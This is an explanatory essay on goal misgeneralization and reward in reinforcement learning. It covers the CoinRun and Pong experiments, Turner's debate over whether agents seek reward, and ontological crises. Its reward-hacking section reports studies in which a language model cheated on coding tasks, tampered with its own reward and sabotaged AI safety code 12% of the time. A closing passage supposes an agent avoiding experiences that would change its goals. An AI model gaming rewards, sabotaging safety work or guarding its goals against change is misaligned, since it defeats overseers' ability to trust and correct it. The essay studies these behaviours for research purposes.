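A low score in a new environment doesn't show that an agent has a wrong goal. When Langosco and colleagues changed the contrast of the CoinRun images, the agent lost its ability to play. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), an agent that easily won at Pong could not return the ball once the researchers hid its opponent. The opponent's height on the screen has a 99.6% correlation with the ball's, so the agent could have learned to rely on the opponent. Like the CoinRun agent, it depended on a feature that was reliable only in training, but it did not go on to achieve something else.

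Langosco and colleagues proposed a way to tell these cases apart. They compare how well two explanations predict an agent's path. One explanation is that the agent is trying to reach some particular square, and the other is that it follows a fixed response to whatever is in front of it. If both are equally likely beforehand, then

P(goal-directed | path) = p_goal / (p_goal + p_fixed)

where each *p* is the probability that the explanation gives to the path. In a 20 × 20 grid, a path to the square where the goal used to be had a probability of 0.9999 of being goal-directed, the same as a path to the correct goal. Wandering at random from an unfamiliar starting point had a probability of 0.07. The researchers generated these paths by rule instead of taking them from trained agents, and they say the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

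A simpler test is to change one thing and see whether the behavior changes. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) considers what happens when a coin is directly in front of a CoinRun agent. The original agent continues to the end of the level, so getting the coin does not fully explain its behavior. An agent trained with coins in many places stops heading for the end, which suggests that it was going there for the coin.

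Psychologists use a similar test to distinguish goals from habits. In Abel and Ho's description, an experimenter moves the water in a maze and checks whether a rat stops going to the old place with minimal retraining. The CoinRun agent does not adjust when the coin moves, so its tendency to go right may be little more than a habit. It has a learned goal in the sense that its behavior reliably produces a particular outcome, but this is weaker evidence of wanting than a plan would be.

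The right fix depends on whether an agent merely fails or plans toward the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a better world model would probably help an agent that merely fails. If an agent plans toward the wrong goal, a better model may only make it more effective at reaching that goal.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

An agent whose goal was the reward number itself would have behaved the same way in CoinRun training as one whose goal was the coin or the end of the level. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with its own reward, can count as a kind of goal misgeneralization.

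In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argues that deep reinforcement learning agents are unlikely by default to come to value their reward signal above everything else. Reward changes the agent's network, making certain actions more likely in certain situations, and he argues that it should not be read as a statement of how good an outcome is.

Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts away trash. According to Turner, the reward strengthens trash-related computations because the robot's network is processing information about trash at the time. If the robot later learns that the button causes these changes, it has no particular reason to press it. Turner argues that although training selects for agents that get high reward, it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot is trained in a room with blue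 walls, nobody expects it to want blue walls. Evolution likewise selected people for leaving descendants without making that their only goal.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments that training will favor an agent that aims at reward whenever the reward doesn't match how well the task was done. Suppose an owner rates 100 cleaning jobs and misjudges five of them, giving 0 for a clean room and 1 for one that only looks clean. A robot that always cleans properly gets 95 points, while one that aims at the rating gets 100. Byrnes answered that an agent learns to aim at the rating only if it tries making a room just look clean, and an agent that already cares about cleaning might avoid trying that. Lukas Finnveden pointed out that such avoidance is less plausible when people's ratings are slightly wrong all the time, because the agent will keep encountering differences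 between the rating and the task.

Other critics argued that an agent does aim at predicted reward if it plans or learns values. Jacob Cannell, for example, wrote that if an agent could foresee how rewards would change it, it could also foresee the rewards and would plan to get them. Q-learning and AlphaZero's search both favor actions with high predicted values. In September 2023, Turner added a note limiting his essay to model-free methods that adjust a policy directly, such as PPO.

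Even these methods can produce an agent that tracks reward. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, gives the example of a recurrent network that chooses between two levers and receives its past rewards as input. If the better lever changes occasionally during training, the network can learn to switch after several failures. It can then keep adapting to changes in reward after training ends and its weights are fixed.

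Planning agents and value learners do choose actions by predicted reward, as the critics say, but those predictions depend on learned features. The CoinRun value function predicted high reward at the wall even when the coin was elsewhere. An agent that used this function to choose actions would pursue the wall because doing so maximized predicted reward. Whether its predictions come to match the real reward depends on whether it encounters enough cases where the two differ.

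The dispute revived when language models began reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Some readers took this as evidence against Turner. He answered that the term covers both finding an unintended solution to a task and seeking the reward signal for its own sake, and that nearly all known cases are of the first kind. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, gradually trained a model toward altering its own reward function. The model altered it in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials.

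Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that it will not arise spontaneously. He had argued that an agent would develop other goals before it had any thoughts about reward, but language models learn the concept of reward during pretraining, so training could reinforce such thoughts from the start. A model's written reasoning is poor evidence of whether it seeks reward, because it may use "reward" just to mean doing well.

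### The same behavior under another description

If reward strengthens the concepts active at the time, its effects should depend on how the agent understands what it is doing. A November 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic provides some of the best evidence for this.

"Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL" describes an experiment in which researchers gave a pretrained language model information about reward hacking, either in additional training documents or in its instructions. They then trained it with reward on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing ones where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to behave badly in situations unrelated to those tasks. For instance, when asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

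The researchers repeated the training with instructions changed slightly to describe reward hacking as acceptable. The model still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks, but its other bad behavior fell by 75% to 90%.

The reward rule was the same in both versions, and the model cheated in both. A likely explanation is that the original training rewarded the model for knowingly doing something wrong. In the text it had learned from, people who do one such thing often do others, so the reward also strengthened related behavior. When the instructions allowed cheating, the model could treat cheating as following instructions instead of as doing something wrong. A robot with no concept of cheating could not distinguish the two.

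The study does not prove this explanation, because changing the instructions may have had other effects. For example, the model may have learned to associate its behavior with the wording used in training, so less of that behavior carried over to tests without that wording. To show that the concept of wrongdoing was responsible, researchers would need to change the model's internal representation of it and see whether the other bad behavior changed too. Still, the study shows that rewarding nearly the same behavior can have very different consequences depending on how it is described.

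### Reward as evidence about value

Turner separates what reward does from what an agent wants. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, makes a similar separation but keeps a single target for the agent. His talk begins with the puzzle that whatever plays the role of reward in the human brain should be simple enough to be innate, yet should also be what people ultimately try to achieve.

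One view is that reward consists of innate signals for things such as food, sex and pain. De Font-Reaulx objects that love and science would then be only means to those signals, and that the ideal life would consist of pressing a button that produced them directly (known as wireheading). Another view is that reward is the achievement of a person's goals, such as proving a theorem or seeing their children flourish. But people have to learn such goals, and if goals define reward, it is unclear what that learning would aim at.

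De Font-Reaulx proposes that reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity, which he calls basic value. He compares them to signals from the retina, which the brain uses to estimate an object's distance. The brain's estimate is of the distance, not the signal. Someone who knows that an electrode is producing a reward signal can discount it, as people discount an optical illusion. Other evidence can also change the estimate of basic value directly. For example, a person who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories.

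The ordinary temporal-difference update still works if the reward signal *o* is correct on average:

𝔼[o | s, a, s′] = u(s, a, s′)

Here *u* is the basic value of a single step. If each state has its own table entry and the usual conditions on learning hold, then the value estimates converge to the correct values. Suppose an apple has a basic value of 1, and eating it produces a signal of 0.5 half the time and 1.5 the other half. The errors cancel out, and the estimate approaches 1.

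An agent's value estimates will not converge on its basic values if the signal is systematically misleading. De Font-Reaulx describes an agent whose basic value is healthy eating but whose signal responds to sugar. If a doughnut has a basic value of 0.2 and always produces a signal of 0.9, the agent's estimate approaches 0.9, and eating more doughnuts will not correct it. The agent needs another source of evidence, such as the calorie count, and a way to tell what that evidence implies about value.

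It is hard to say what would make a real animal's signal misleading. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in motivation and does not require anything in the world to correspond to it. In his example, a man named Kurt optimizes for holiness, and we could explain his psychology even if nothing is holy. If an animal pursues sugar all its life, an observer may be unable to tell whether it misjudges the value of healthy food or simply values sugar. The proposal predicts the same behavior as the standard account for an agent that learns only from a fixed reward with the ordinary update.

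### When the categories change

A goal defined in terms of a concept can stop making sense when the agent revises the concept. In 2011 Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is the set of things that exist in its model of the world.

Suppose the cleaning robot's goal is to be in the kitchen, which its model treats as one place. It then learns a better model in which the kitchen consists of a cooking area and a pantry. The old goal does not determine whether being in the pantry counts. De Blanc considered matching the states of the old and new models so that both make similar predictions, and then carrying the goal over. The robot could dock in the kitchen in the old model but can dock only in the cooking area in the new one, so the cooking area is the better match for "kitchen". The method is less helpful when the new model has nothing that behaves like the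 old concept.

AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for a broader problem. An agent's features may occur together in one model or environment but separately in another, which makes a goal that depended on them unclear. In CoinRun, for example, "at the coin" and "at the end of the level" described the same situation in training but different situations at test.

A fixed reward signal stays the same even if the agent's goal does not survive the change in categories. If the robot assigns its old value for the kitchen to both new areas, it can go to each one and try to dock. It receives a reward of 10 in the cooking area and nothing in the pantry, so it soon learns different values for them. Aronowitz argued that a bounded agent may do better by updating its categories more slowly than its values. In this case the categories change first, and the robot can then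 use reward to update its values.

But the agent receives reward only for what it does. If the robot never enters the pantry, the value it assigns to the pantry may stay wrong indefinitely. An agent that understood its own training might even avoid experiences that would change its goals, as Byrnes suggested in his reply to Christiano.

The CoinRun agents were no longer learning when the researchers moved the coin. If they had kept learning, they would have come to value the end of the level less, because reaching it no longer brought a reward. They would probably also have learned to go for the coin, since even an agent that ignores it runs into it in about half of the levels. If the coin had always been on a platform off their usual route, they might have learned only that the end of the level was worthless.
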